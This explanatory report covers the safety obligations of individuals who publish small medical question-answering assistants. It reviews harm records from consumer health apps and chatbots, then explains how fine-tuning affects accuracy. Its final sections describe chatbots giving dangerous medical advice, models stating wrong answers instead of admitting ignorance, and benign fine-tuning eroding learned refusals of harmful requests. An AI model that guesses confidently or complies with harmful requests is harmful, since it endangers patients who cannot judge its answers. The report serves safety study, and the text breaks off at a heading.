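# Safety obligations for individuals who publish small medical question-answering assistants

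## Small medical assistants and the people who publish them

A small medical assistant is a program that answers medical questions using a small language model or a commercial chatbot configured for the purpose. Companies, hospitals, students, clinicians and hobbyists all build them. An individual publisher is a person who builds or adapts an assistant and makes it available to others without the backing of a company or hospital. Until recently the work needed a team, so it is a fairly new question how much an individual should test before release, what warnings to give, and how closely the answers should follow medical sources.

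*The VIBE-HI framework* (Alqheedan and Alzughaibi, 2026), a proposal for governing software that clinicians build with AI, describes a researcher who produced a complete platform for analysing protein data from four plain-language prompts. The work took under ten minutes and cost less than two dollars, and the researcher wrote none of the code.

People working alone account for a large share of open-model downloads. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, with more than two million of them, models from users with no listed affiliation drew 38.7% of downloads, against 27.5% for organisations in the United States, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which covers 2020 to 2025. Many of those downloads are of image generation models, so these figures are weak evidence about medical models. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood,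 2026) gives a closer measure, counting 6,233 medical chatbots in OpenAI's store of customised chatbots in January 2026. More than half of them, 3,346, came from developers who had published only one.

### The parts of an assistant

A language model is a program that extends a piece of text one fragment at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. In a medical assistant, it words the answers and also supplies the facts, unless another part of the assistant does. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the parameter count roughly limits how much the model can retain. A small model therefore has less room for information about rare drugs and unusual drug combinations.

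"Small" here means roughly 1 to 15 billion parameters. At the usual precision, a 3-billion-parameter model takes up about 6 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) covers four models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, all run through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. One of them, MedGemma 1.5 4B, is a general Google model with extra training on clinical text.

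A developer releases open weights by publishing a model's parameters for anyone to download, run, alter and pass on. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data drew 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025, so someone who starts from an open model often cannot find out which medical texts it was trained on.

Fine-tuning trains such a base model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. It changes the model's parameters, and so both the style and the content of its answers. It can work well when the task is narrow. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 3-billion-parameter models to judge whether a medical abstract supports a given claim. Average accuracy rose from about 51% to 73%, level with far larger models. Answering a patient's open question is a much broader task.

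The publisher can also steer a model without retraining it. One way is a system prompt, a block of instructions that the program places before every question to set the scope, tone and format of the answer. Another is retrieval, in which the program searches a document collection before the model answers and adds passages from it to the question. The passages give the model facts it may never have learned and sources to cite. Generating answers this way is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

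### Four kinds of release

The same assistant can reach the public in several ways, and the choice settles what the publisher can still do once something goes wrong.

| Release | Who can use it | Who can see the conversations | Can the publisher recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights with a model card | Anyone with a suitable computer | Whoever runs that copy | No |
| Hosted demo | Anyone with the link, often without an account | The publisher, if the code records them | Yes, except for copies others have made |
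| Custom GPT | Anyone signed in to ChatGPT who has access | The user and OpenAI, but not the builder | Yes, and OpenAI can withdraw it too |
| App | Anyone who installs it or opens the website | The publisher, and any company whose model the app calls | Yes if it depends on the publisher's server; not reliably if the model sits on the user's device |

Model weights are hard to withdraw because downloaded copies keep working after the publisher deletes the page. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how people use open models, points out that a large deployment can count as a single download if the user fetches the model once and never returns to the public version. Other people also convert models, especially small and popular ones, to formats that suit home computers and upload them under other names. The publisher's corrections don't reach these copies.

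Publishers should include a model card with the weights, stating the model's intended use, performance and limits. The quality of these cards varies a good deal. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports earlier work that scored Hugging Face cards from 0 to 5 and found better documentation among the 1,000 most downloaded models than among the 1,000 least downloaded. A newcomer's first model usually starts with few downloads.

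A hosted demo is a web page where visitors type a question and the publisher's copy of the model answers. Hugging Face calls these Spaces. According to its *Spaces Overview*, anyone can use a public Space, read its source code and clone it, while the owner can pause it or make it private at any time. A "protected" setting on paid plans hides the code but keeps the app public. A free personal account can host up to two demos on the site's shared graphics processors, while the cheapest dedicated processor costs $0.40 an hour, or about $290 a month if it runs continuously.

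A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user, the builder, configures without programming by writing a system prompt, uploading reference files and adding tools. OpenAI runs the model and keeps the conversations. Builders cannot view individual chats, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. However, a GPT can send parts of a user's message to an outside service, which the builder may control. Ogundoyin and colleagues found this feature on only 170 of the medical GPTs they collected.

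Personal ChatGPT accounts can no longer create or publish custom GPTs, and OpenAI plans to retire existing ones, with December 11, 2026 as the standard date. Blanco (2026), in *Retiro de GPT personalizados*, a Spanish-language guide to the change, gives that date for all plans and adds that links to the old GPTs will stop opening. Their successors are plugins, which package instructions with connections to other services. However, according to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, access to a public GPT does not guarantee access to its replacement. Custom GPTs are still useful as evidence because researchers have audited thousands of them.

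With an app, the publisher builds the website or phone program and either runs the model or pays a company for access to one. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why can't my clients' dialogues be archived?*, a GPT builder complained that they couldn't help clients because they couldn't read their chats. Someone replied that a self-built service would give the builder control over almost all the data, but the builder would have to pay for every client's use and manage who gets in. For a medical app, that control also means holding strangers' health information.

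### An invented assistant

The following example is hypothetical, and its figures are stipulations chosen for ease of calculation.

A pharmacy student in the United States assembles 20,000 question-and-answer pairs about drug interactions from public drug labels, holds back 200 as a test, and fine-tunes an open model with 3 billion parameters on the rest. The model gets 184 of the 200 right. The student then adds a search over PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical papers, publishes the weights with a short model card, and hosts a public web demo on a free account. No pharmacist or doctor has reviewed the answers.

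Suppose a visitor asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. The correct answer is that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. The search fetches the five abstracts that best match the question. The program adds them to the system prompt, which instructs the model to answer from the abstracts and cite them, and passes the combined text to the model. The model then writes a paragraph with an average of three citations. Whether the visitor gets the correct answer depends on whether the search finds the right abstracts, whether the model uses them properly, and how fine-tuning affected the model's own knowledge.

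The student has put three claims on the demo page: "Evidence-based drug interaction answers", "Check whether your medicines are safe to take together" and "92% accurate". The line "For education only. Not medical advice." appears at the foot of the page in smaller type. The student repeats the accuracy figure in the model card without describing the test.

About 300 people a month use the demo, which earns no money. They ask 1,000 questions, and the assistant produces about 3,000 citations in its answers. Visitors ask 600 of the questions about medicines that they or a relative take, and the other 400 come from students and health workers. For 50 of the 1,000 questions, the correct answer is that the combination is dangerous, and 30 of those concern a medicine that the visitor or a relative takes. The United States accounts for 500 questions, the European Union for 300, the United Kingdom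 for 100 and other places for 100. Another 25 people a month download the weights. The student sees none of this breakdown because the demo has no sign-in and keeps a daily count of questions but no record of their text.

If each visitor's monthly use counts as one conversation, the invented assistant has 3,600 in its first year, more than most real ones. Of the 6,233 medical GPTs that Ogundoyin and colleagues found, only 358 (5.7%) had ever reached 1,000 conversations, and about 86% had fewer than 100. But 15 had 100,000 or more, so a publisher cannot assume the audience will be small.

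### Three senses of obligation

People who argue about what the student "has to" do are often talking about different things.

A legal duty is one that a regulator or a court can enforce, even if the student has never heard of it. The claims a student makes on the page help determine whether the software counts as a medical device, and a student who gives the software away may still count as its manufacturer. A regulator can announce that it won't enforce a rule in some kinds of cases, which lowers the student's risk of a penalty but doesn't remove the duty.

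Publishers must follow platform and licence conditions because they accepted them by opening an account or building on someone else's model. For example, OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires that, before a plugin that connects to a server can enter the public directory, its developer supply a verified identity, five test cases the plugin should handle and three in which it should not act. OpenAI rejects submissions that fall short. The company can change such terms at any time and writes them partly to protect itself, so meeting them is weak evidence that an assistant is safe.

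Whatever the law and the platform require, a careful person also owes something to those put at risk, including people who never touched the assistant, such as a father whose daughter typed in the names of his tablets. The student arguably owes less to a visitor who can judge the answer, such as a pharmacist looking for a starting point in the literature, because the assistant is free, nobody has to use it, and an honest warning leaves the choice with the visitor. These reasons are much weaker for the 600 questions from people asking about their own family's medicines, because those people came to the page because they could not judge. A careful publisher therefore has to consider who will use the assistant, and "Check whether your medicines are safe to take together" invites the public.

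### What is different about working alone

Rules for medical software were developed with organisations in mind. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi argue that the main regulatory frameworks assume identifiable authors, predictable behaviour and a documented development process, and that software a clinician generates by prompting, without reading the code, meets none of these assumptions. They add that such a clinician has no senior engineer to object. The student is in much the same position, and also lacks clinical staff to read the answers and a quality system, which is the set of written procedures a company uses to test changes, log complaints and correct faults.

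The student has 200 questions and nobody to mark them. Jin and colleagues at the National Library of Medicine worked with models of the same size, but they trained on 1.5 million examples, had three annotators with biomedical training check a sample of the training labels, and tested on 14,274 claim-and-article pairs.

Lack of money is a weaker excuse for skipping basic testing than it seems. Hariprasad, an independent researcher with no funding, used personal hardware to evaluate small models on three public sets of medical questions (*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models*, 2026). However, an individual can't easily pay for a clinician's time or a study of what users do with the answers.

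Most individuals also can't contact past users about a mistake. A company that discovers a fault in a device can write to its customers, but the student doesn't have users' addresses. If the assistant has been wrongly calling one combination safe for three months, the student can fix the demo and post a notice, but the people who relied on the old answer will probably never see it. A publisher would also be unwise to treat a rising visitor count as a sign that the answers are right. Ogundoyin and colleagues found that 91% of medical GPTs had no ratings, and that among the 1,000 most used, the number of conversations had almost no correlation with accuracy (about −0.03). Their accuracy scores are rough, since they tested each GPT on only one clinical scenario, repeated five times.

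The student could start recording questions and answers to catch mistakes, but that would mean storing the medication lists of 300 strangers a month on a hobby account.

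## Documented harms from amateur and consumer health tools

Small medical assistants are too new to have much of a safety record. Phone apps that give medical advice have a longer one, and individuals built a fair number of them. Researchers who tested these apps against known correct answers found errors that could endanger users, but they rarely identified anyone who had been injured. The student in the invented example could easily take a lack of complaints as good news, so it matters why so few injured users have been identified.

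### Insulin-dose calculators

People with type 1 diabetes inject fast-acting insulin before meals and have to work out the dose. The usual formula adds two numbers. The first is the carbohydrate in the meal divided by the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers for that person. The second is the current blood glucose minus the target, divided by the drop that one unit produces. If one unit covers 10 grams and lowers glucose by 2 mmol/L, the dose for a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, at a glucose of 10 and a target of 6, is 6 + 2 = 8 units. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, and too much can push it dangerously low, though overdoses are rarely fatal.

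For *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose* (2015), Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues searched the UK Apple and Android app stores in August 2013 and found 46 insulin dose calculators. Two reviewers independently tested each app with simulated data. In 31 of the 46 (67%), a user who entered everything correctly could still get a wrong or inappropriate dose. Only one app had no problems.

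Most apps did the arithmetic correctly but had clinical flaws. Of the 21 apps whose formula the reviewers obtained, 18 gave the expected result when all the inputs were present and sensible. However, 13 apps treated a blank glucose field as a reading of zero. In the example above, such an app would calculate the second part as (0 − 6) ÷ 2 = −3 and recommend 3 units, when the meal alone needs 6. Six apps didn't reduce the meal dose for a user whose glucose was already below target. Most (35) left users to allow for insulin still active from an earlier injection, so a second correction two hours after the first could stack on top of it. American apps used one form of the carbohydrate factor and most German apps used its inverse, but half of all the apps didn't make clear which form to enter. According to Huckvale and colleagues, mixing the two up always leads to too much insulin.

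The student tested the assistant on 200 tidy questions from the same labels as the training data, a test similar to the one these calculators passed. A visitor may misspell a drug or forget to mention a daily aspirin, which is similar to leaving the glucose field empty.

When Huckvale and colleagues wrote to the developers of the calculator apps they had reviewed, many described their app as a personal project, often for a relative or friend with diabetes. The reviewers saw no sign of bad faith, but noted that people running such projects can rarely afford expert advice, formal testing or updates. Paid apps had problems about as often as free ones. Users had downloaded the calculators at least 105,000 times by October 2014. By the end of the nine-month review, developers had fixed one of the known faults, and about nine in ten of the apps were still available.

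The reviewers examined software and did not follow patients, so they could offer no evidence of actual injuries. The closest evidence comes from a later survey of people with diabetes on social media, *Popular Diabetes Apps and the Impact of Diabetes App Use* (2019). Of the respondents with type 1 diabetes, 120 used an app to calculate insulin doses, and 29 of them, about a quarter, had received erroneous results. These figures include only errors that users noticed and do not show whether anyone was harmed. *An App a Day* (Pathak, Bain and Pacifici, 2020) identified 71 diabetes apps on the Apple store, of which only 16 were regulated.

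### Mole-checking apps

From 2011, several apps offered to judge from a phone photo whether a mole might be melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths. Researchers in Pittsburgh tested four of these apps on 188 photos of skin lesions, 60 of which laboratory examination had shown to be melanomas. Three of the apps classed at least 30% of the melanomas as unconcerning, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Inaccurate Diagnoses of Melanoma by Smartphone Apps Could Delay Doctor Visits* (2013). The best of those three missed 18 of the 60 and the worst missed 56, according to Live Science's *Smartphone Apps for Skin Cancer*. The fourth app sent each photo to a dermatologist for $5 and missed one melanoma out of 53. The apps carried disclaimers calling their output educational.

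In February 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, announced cases against the marketers of MelApp and Mole Detective, two apps advertised as able to assess melanoma risk. Health Discovery Corporation sold MelApp for $1.99. Kristi Kimball and her company had developed Mole Detective in 2012 and passed the marketing that August to a British businessman, Avrom Lasarow, and his company. The FTC alleged that none of them had adequate evidence that the apps worked as advertised. Health Discovery Corporation had to pay $17,963 and Kimball $3,930. Neither may claim that an app detects melanoma unless clinical tests on people support the claim. Lasarow settled later, and the FTC suspended the $58,623 judgment because he couldn't pay.

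Kimball, a developer with her own company, is probably the closest example in this record of an individual publisher facing a regulator. The FTC's case concerned the sellers' claims, and the agency identified no customer in its announcements whose cancer went untreated. Such harm would be hard to prove, because the patient would have to show that a doctor would have caught the melanoma earlier and that the app was the reason they didn't see one.

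*Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed nine studies of six named apps and concluded that users could not rely on them to detect all skin cancers. The best-studied app, SkinVision, caught 80% of cancerous and precancerous lesions and correctly cleared 78% of harmless ones. These figures probably overstate its accuracy in ordinary use, because clinicians chose the lesions and took the photos. SkinVision is a commercial product with the European CE mark, which the review judged inadequate protection for the public.

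Apps can also raise too many alarms. *Advancements in Diagnosis of Neoplastic and Inflammatory Skin Diseases* (2025) reports that in a study of 1,204 pigmented lesions, SkinVision labelled 27 times as many "high risk" as dermatologists did. That means unnecessary biopsies and worry. FDAnews' *Dermatology Apps Inconsistent, Not FDA Approved, Says JAMA Study* reports that researchers examined 41 AI skin apps on sale in late 2023 and found that none had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

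Shah and Agarwal (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, gave 102 photos, half of them of cancers, to ChatGPT and three skin apps. On average, the four gave the right diagnosis 22% of the time and flagged 47% of the cancers as malignant. The two researchers then built an amateur version of their own, using OpenAI's tools to train a GPT on 554 more images from the same collection. They expected it to do better than ordinary ChatGPT, but it did not. Someone who had skipped that comparison could reasonably have advertised the tool as a specialist. The study used GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the 22% is a poor guide to current chatbots. As of July 2026, according to the review *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, the evidence still did not support using phone apps on their own to diagnose melanoma.

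### Instant Blood Pressure

Instant Blood Pressure was an app sold by AuraLife, a small California company. It displayed a blood pressure reading when the user covered the phone's camera with a finger and held the phone to the chest. Between June 2014 and July 2015 buyers downloaded it more than 148,000 times, and it spent 156 days among the 50 most downloaded apps on iTunes.

Doctors at Johns Hopkins compared the smartphone app Instant Blood Pressure with a validated arm-cuff monitor in 85 adults (HealthDay, *AHA: Too Many Errors With Smartphone Blood Pressure App*, 2016). The app was off by an average of 12.4 points for the upper number and 10.1 for the lower. It also displayed a normal reading for 78% of the people whose blood pressure was high (Plante, O'Kelly and colleagues, *User experience of instant blood pressure*, 2018). The company behind the app called the study's methods faulty,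 KQED reported, and the lead researcher defended them.

In 2016 AuraLife settled with the FTC, which had charged it with claiming that its app measured blood pressure as accurately as a cuff. The FTC also alleged that the company's owner had given the app a five-star review without disclosing the connection. The $595,945 judgment was suspended because the defendants couldn't pay, and AuraLife (2016) stressed that it had admitted no fault. Similar apps stayed on sale, some of them labelled as pranks. When Consumerist asked why (*Pressing Your Phone Camera Against Your Finger*, 2016), the FTC replied that its resources were limited and that it had made an example of the most popular app. An assistant with 300 visitors a month is unlikely to attract similar FTC action.

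The Johns Hopkins group also asked 81 participants their opinion of the app before showing them the cuff readings. Three quarters enjoyed using it and 52% thought it accurate. People whose app reading was well above their own guess enjoyed it less than people whose reading matched. Plante and colleagues suggest that falsely reassuring readings may have helped sales. Their sample was small and recruited in clinics, so the link to sales is a plausible guess. Nobody documented an injury here either. The people most at risk were those with high blood pressure who saw a normal reading and put off treatment, which can lead to a stroke or heart attack years later.

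### Chatbots

The two best-known chatbot cases before 2026 involved organisations. One was Tessa, which the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to people worried about their eating. Researchers at Washington University in St Louis designed it to give scripted replies and tested an earlier version in a trial with 700 women at risk. The company that hosted it later added generative AI. A fault came to light in May 2023, when Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, went looking for problems and posted screenshots of Tessa recommending a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories and regular weighing. This is common dieting advice, but it is dangerous for people with an eating disorder. The association took Tessa offline within days. No injury has been confirmed.

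*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT, read that bromide could replace chloride, and ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

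His doctors published the case in 2025 in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. They never saw his conversation, so the exact question and answer are unknown. Ruani reports in *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist* that when the doctors asked ChatGPT a similar question, it again mentioned bromide without warning that it was toxic. Illingworth tried the man's question on four chatbots in October 2026 and none repeated the mistake, though their answers left out important information. OpenAI can improve its model for every user at once, which someone who has released a model's weights cannot do.

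The cases that reached the news in 2026 also concern ChatGPT itself. A woman in Seattle with severe epilepsy died after using ChatGPT to help cut her dose of lamotrigine, a drug that prevents seizures, from 400 mg towards zero. Doctors called the taper unsafe, and her parents are suing OpenAI (The Straits Times, *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything*, 2026). A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice kept him from seeking treatment (ARY News, *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment*, 2026). His complaint concerns a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (Bonk, *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor*, 2026). A third lawsuit blames unlicensed medical advice for a man's mental health crisis (CBS News, September 2026). Courts have not yet tested the claims in these lawsuits.

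As of early December 2026, there seem to be no news reports or published cases of an injury traced to a medical assistant that an individual built.

### Insulin systems that patients built themselves

Some people with diabetes have built systems that do much more than a dose calculator, and their record is good. They connected a wearable glucose sensor, which gives a reading about every five minutes, to an insulin pump and wrote software that adjusts the pump automatically. Dana Lewis, Scott Leibrand and Ben West published the design of one such system, OpenAPS, in 2015, before any company sold a comparable product in the United States. Others built Loop, for the iPhone, and AndroidAPS. Volunteers gave this software away although it can kill its user, which on its face is riskier than publishing a chatbot.

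In May 2019 the FDA warned patients and doctors against using unauthorised diabetes devices. It had received a report that someone had overdosed on insulin and needed medical treatment after using an unauthorised program for reading a glucose sensor together with an unauthorised dosing system.

Burnside and colleagues (2022) ran the CREATE trial in New Zealand, randomly assigning 97 children and adults with type 1 diabetes to either an automated AndroidAPS system using the OpenAPS algorithm (44 people) or an ordinary pump with a sensor (53 people). The main measure was the share of the day that glucose stayed within the target range. Over 24 weeks, it rose from 61% to 71% in the AndroidAPS group and fell from 58% to 55% in the other. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. No one in either group had ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused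 by a lack of insulin, or a severe episode of low glucose.

Trial volunteers get equipment and support from trained staff, so their results may be better than those of people on their own. But Lum and colleagues (2021) had already followed 558 people starting Loop in daily life, and their time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months. Participants also reported far fewer severe lows than they recalled from the previous three months, though that comparison depends on memory. In January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, a version of Loop prepared by a non-profit as a regulated product.

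The people who wrote the insulin calculators were working on the same disease, often for the same reason, to help a relative or friend. The difference seems to lie in how the projects worked. The biggest advantage of software used with a glucose sensor was feedback. If the software gives the wrong dose, the sensor usually shows glucose drifting within an hour or two, and an alarm can wake the user. A visitor who is wrongly told that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin gets no such warning before the bleeding starts.

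The builders of OpenAPS also planned for failure. The system changes the pump only through temporary settings that lapse after about 30 minutes, so if the computer crashes, the pump goes back to its normal programme. Users cap how much insulin the system may give. AndroidAPS unlocks its functions in stages, starting with one in which the app only suggests doses and the user decides. Users had to assemble or compile their own copy from instructions instead of downloading a finished app. This shut out some people who would have benefited, but it also meant that users understood what they were running. Many of them shared their glucose records with researchers, which helped a hobby project produce evidence that a regulator would accept.

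The student could copy some of this by making a demo refuse questions about certain drugs, or by opening it first to a few pharmacists. The student could not copy the feedback, because a web page doesn't measure what happens to visitors afterwards. The insulin systems are also a success story chosen in hindsight, and other amateur medical projects may have gone badly without anyone studying them.

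### What a lack of reports can show

An injury from an amateur assistant is documented only if the user acts on a wrong answer, is harmed, suspects the assistant and reports it to someone who records such cases. Doctors found the cause in the bromide case because bromide poisoning is now so rare that they had to ask where the bromide came from. Bleeding in people on warfarin is common, so a doctor treating it would ask about ibuprofen but probably not whether a website had said it was safe to take.

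Each month, 30 visitors ask the invented assistant about a dangerous combination that they or a relative actually take, or 360 a year. Suppose that the assistant wrongly reassures 8% of them, that 1% of those people are seriously injured as a result, and that 1% of the injuries lead to a complaint to the student. These rates are guesses, chosen only to illustrate the calculation. They give about 0.3 injuries a year and a 99.7% chance that the student receives no complaint. If the assistant instead got half of the dangerous combinations wrong, there would be 1.8 injuries a year, and the chance of no complaint would still be 98.2%. A year without complaints is therefore almost no evidence of which of the two assistants is online. Following up every visitor would help, but even then the worse assistant would go through about one year in six without an injury.

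The total harm from amateur assistants is probably small at present, because most have few users, and many of those users also have a pharmacist or a package leaflet to correct a bad answer. An individual user's risk, however, depends on the quality of the answer and on whether anyone else checks it. This reasoning also would not apply to an assistant that became popular.

Another reason the documented cases skew toward large companies is that a family suing OpenAI has a defendant with money and often a saved conversation to use as evidence. A family harmed by the student's demo would have neither, because the demo keeps no text and the student has no revenue.

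The FDA learned of the 2019 overdose from a voluntary report about a medical device, but few people would think of a free web page as a device. In 2015, Huckvale and colleagues called for regulators, accreditation bodies or researchers to track harm from medical apps systematically. No such scheme appears to cover the assistants that individuals publish.

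## What fine-tuning does to a small model's medical accuracy and safety

Few people who get a wrong answer from a small assistant will report it, so the publisher has to find the mistakes before release. Many of them start in fine-tuning, where they are easy to miss. The training loss measures how far the model's answers are from the examples, so it can fall just as smoothly when the examples are wrong.

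### Adapting a model step by step

The student first has to choose a base model, and one with a medical name isn't necessarily more accurate on medical questions. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. MedGemma 1.5 4B, which Google built on its general Gemma 3, got 69.1% right, while Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model of about the same size from Alibaba, got 76.8%. Developers also often release a model in two versions, one that only continues text and one further trained to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. A student who picks the first version by mistake starts with a model that declines few such requests even before fine-tuning.

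The student next needs question-and-answer pairs. Writing 20,000 by hand would take months, so the student would probably have a larger language model write them from the drug labels. That can work well. Jin and colleagues had a panel of models rate their training examples on a five-point scale, and in a sample of 100 the ratings matched the agreed human verdict 74 times. The three human annotators, each working alone, matched it 54, 57 and 69 times. But Jin and colleagues knew this only because they had people check the sample.

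Drug labels list known interactions but rarely state that two medicines are safe together. If the student's program writes "no known interaction" whenever a label doesn't mention a combination, the model learns to reassure people about combinations that nobody has studied. Spelling and formatting checks would not catch this problem. And if all 19,800 training examples contain a confident answer, the model has no examples of declining to give one.

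Most hobbyists fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. A language model keeps most of its parameters in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves these unchanged and learns a correction to each, which it stores as the product of two much thinner matrices. For example, a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix holds about 4.2 million numbers. With a "rank" of 16, the two thin matrices (2,048 by 16 and 16 by 2,048) hold 65,536 in total, less than 2% as many. Training then fits on a single graphics card and produces a small file that the publisher can merge into the base model.

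The small file can still change the model's behaviour a lot. Training can also go wrong through a simple formatting mismatch. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's text from their own. If the student trains with one arrangement of markers and the demo sends another, the model still answers, but its answers are worse.

Finally, the student tests the model on the 200 held-back questions. This would catch a model that had learned nothing. But because all 200 questions are about drug interactions, it can't catch a change in the model's behaviour on other topics.

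### How small models score without retrieval

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of exam questions, without search. Guessing scores 25% on MedQA, which has four options per question, and 10% on MedXpertQA, which is harder and has ten. The Gemma 3 figures come from Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* and the others from the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*.

| Model | Year of release | MedQA | MedXpertQA (text questions) |
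|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (general) | 2025 | 50.7 | 11.6 |
| MedGemma 1 4B | 2025 | 64.4 | 14.2 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 2026 | 69.1 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3 VL 4B (general) | 2025 | 76.8 | 17.5 |
| MedGemma 1 27B | 2025 | 85.3 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (large, general) | 2025 | 95.1 | 78.2 |

Small models have improved quickly on MedQA, the easier exam. Google released MedGemma 2 on December 3, 2026, and its smaller version scores 82.3%, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026). A model with 27 billion parameters scored about the same in 2025. On MedXpertQA, however, every 4-billion-parameter model in the table scored within eight points of random guessing, while Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, answered more than three quarters of the questions correctly.

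Open medical models also did worse than configured chatbots (custom GPTs) in the one audit that compared them directly (Ogundoyin and colleagues). The best of the ten open models scored 0.648 for factual accuracy, against 0.924 for custom GPTs, though most of the ten dated from 2023 or 2024.

Publishers often release a compressed copy because it runs on cheaper hardware. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents the model as a basis for clinical tools on servers or offline devices. According to *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026), the compressed version for phones needs only 4 to 5 gigabytes, and Google has published no accuracy scores for it. A student who tests the full model but publishes the compressed one has not tested the model that visitors will use.

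### Why exam scores rise faster than reliability

A four-option exam question includes the correct answer, so a model that can rule out two wrong options and guess between the others will be right half the time. A visitor to the demo supplies no options, so the model has to produce the answer itself.

Developers also train models on the kinds of question they later test. MedGemma 1 4B scored 67.6% on EHRQA, a set of questions about artificial patient records, 3.3 points below the general model it came from. For version 1.5, Google added 9,809 EHRQA question-answer pairs to the training data and tested on separate ones, and the score rose to 89.6%. On EHRNoteQA, another set of questions about patient records that Google had kept out of development entirely, the score rose from 79.4% to 80.4%. Most of the improvement therefore seems specific to one style of question. On PubMedQA, which asks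 yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts, the score fell from 73.4% to 67.6%.

These scores also depend on the wording of the instructions. Google's researchers tuned their instructions by hand and noted that changes sometimes had a significant effect. Visitors to a demo won't phrase their questions to suit the model.

I think the most important difference, which would remain even if the exam were perfectly designed, is that a wrong guess scores no worse than a blank on the exam but can seriously harm someone taking warfarin. For that person, "I can't answer that, ask a pharmacist" is a good answer.

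Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to guess. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) trained a Google model on a mix of facts it already knew and facts it didn't. The model learned the new facts more slowly, and as it learned them it gave more wrong answers to other questions, probably because each new fact trained it to state something it had no basis for. Interactions between rare drugs are often new facts for a small model.

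A larger model would know more of these facts, but it would not necessarily guess less. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many subjects and measures how often a model that fails to answer correctly gives a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort settings, although Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers of any model (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). It was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for the weaker Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

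All of these models are far larger than anything the student could run at home, so the differences between them must come mostly from how the companies trained them. These differences matter a lot in practice because assistants with the same accuracy can give very different numbers of wrong answers. If two assistants each answer 82 of 100 questions correctly, one that guesses on 59% of the other 18 gives about 11 wrong answers, while one that guesses on 4% gives fewer than one.

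### Losing refusals

Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as requests for help poisoning someone. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning can undo part of this training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, on Alpaca, a widely used collection of harmless instructions and answers. The model then complied with 16.1% of a set of harmful requests, up from 0.3% before fine-tuning. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8%.

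Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. The usual explanation is that refusing is a learned habit, and training that rewards only helpful answers weakens it.

Later work reproduced the effect and found that some harmless data weakens a model's safety much more than the rest. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What Is in Your Safe Data?*, selected 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal calculations. After training on them, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on randomly chosen examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or maths questions. Answers drawn from drug labels are often lists too, though nobody seems to have tested whether they have the same effect.

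Medical models show a similar weakness. Han and colleagues (2024) built *MedSafetyBench*, a set of harmful medical requests, and found that the public medical models they tested complied with these requests more often than safety-trained general models did. Further training on safe replies to such requests reduced the problem without lowering medical scores. Bianchi and colleagues (2023) had found similarly that general models became much safer when about 3% of their training data were examples of safe refusals. For the student, that would mean adding around 600 examples to the existing 19,800.

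A student who asks the demo only about drug interactions would never notice the loss, but a visitor in distress who asks about a fatal dose might notice it.

### When bad advice changes more than medicine

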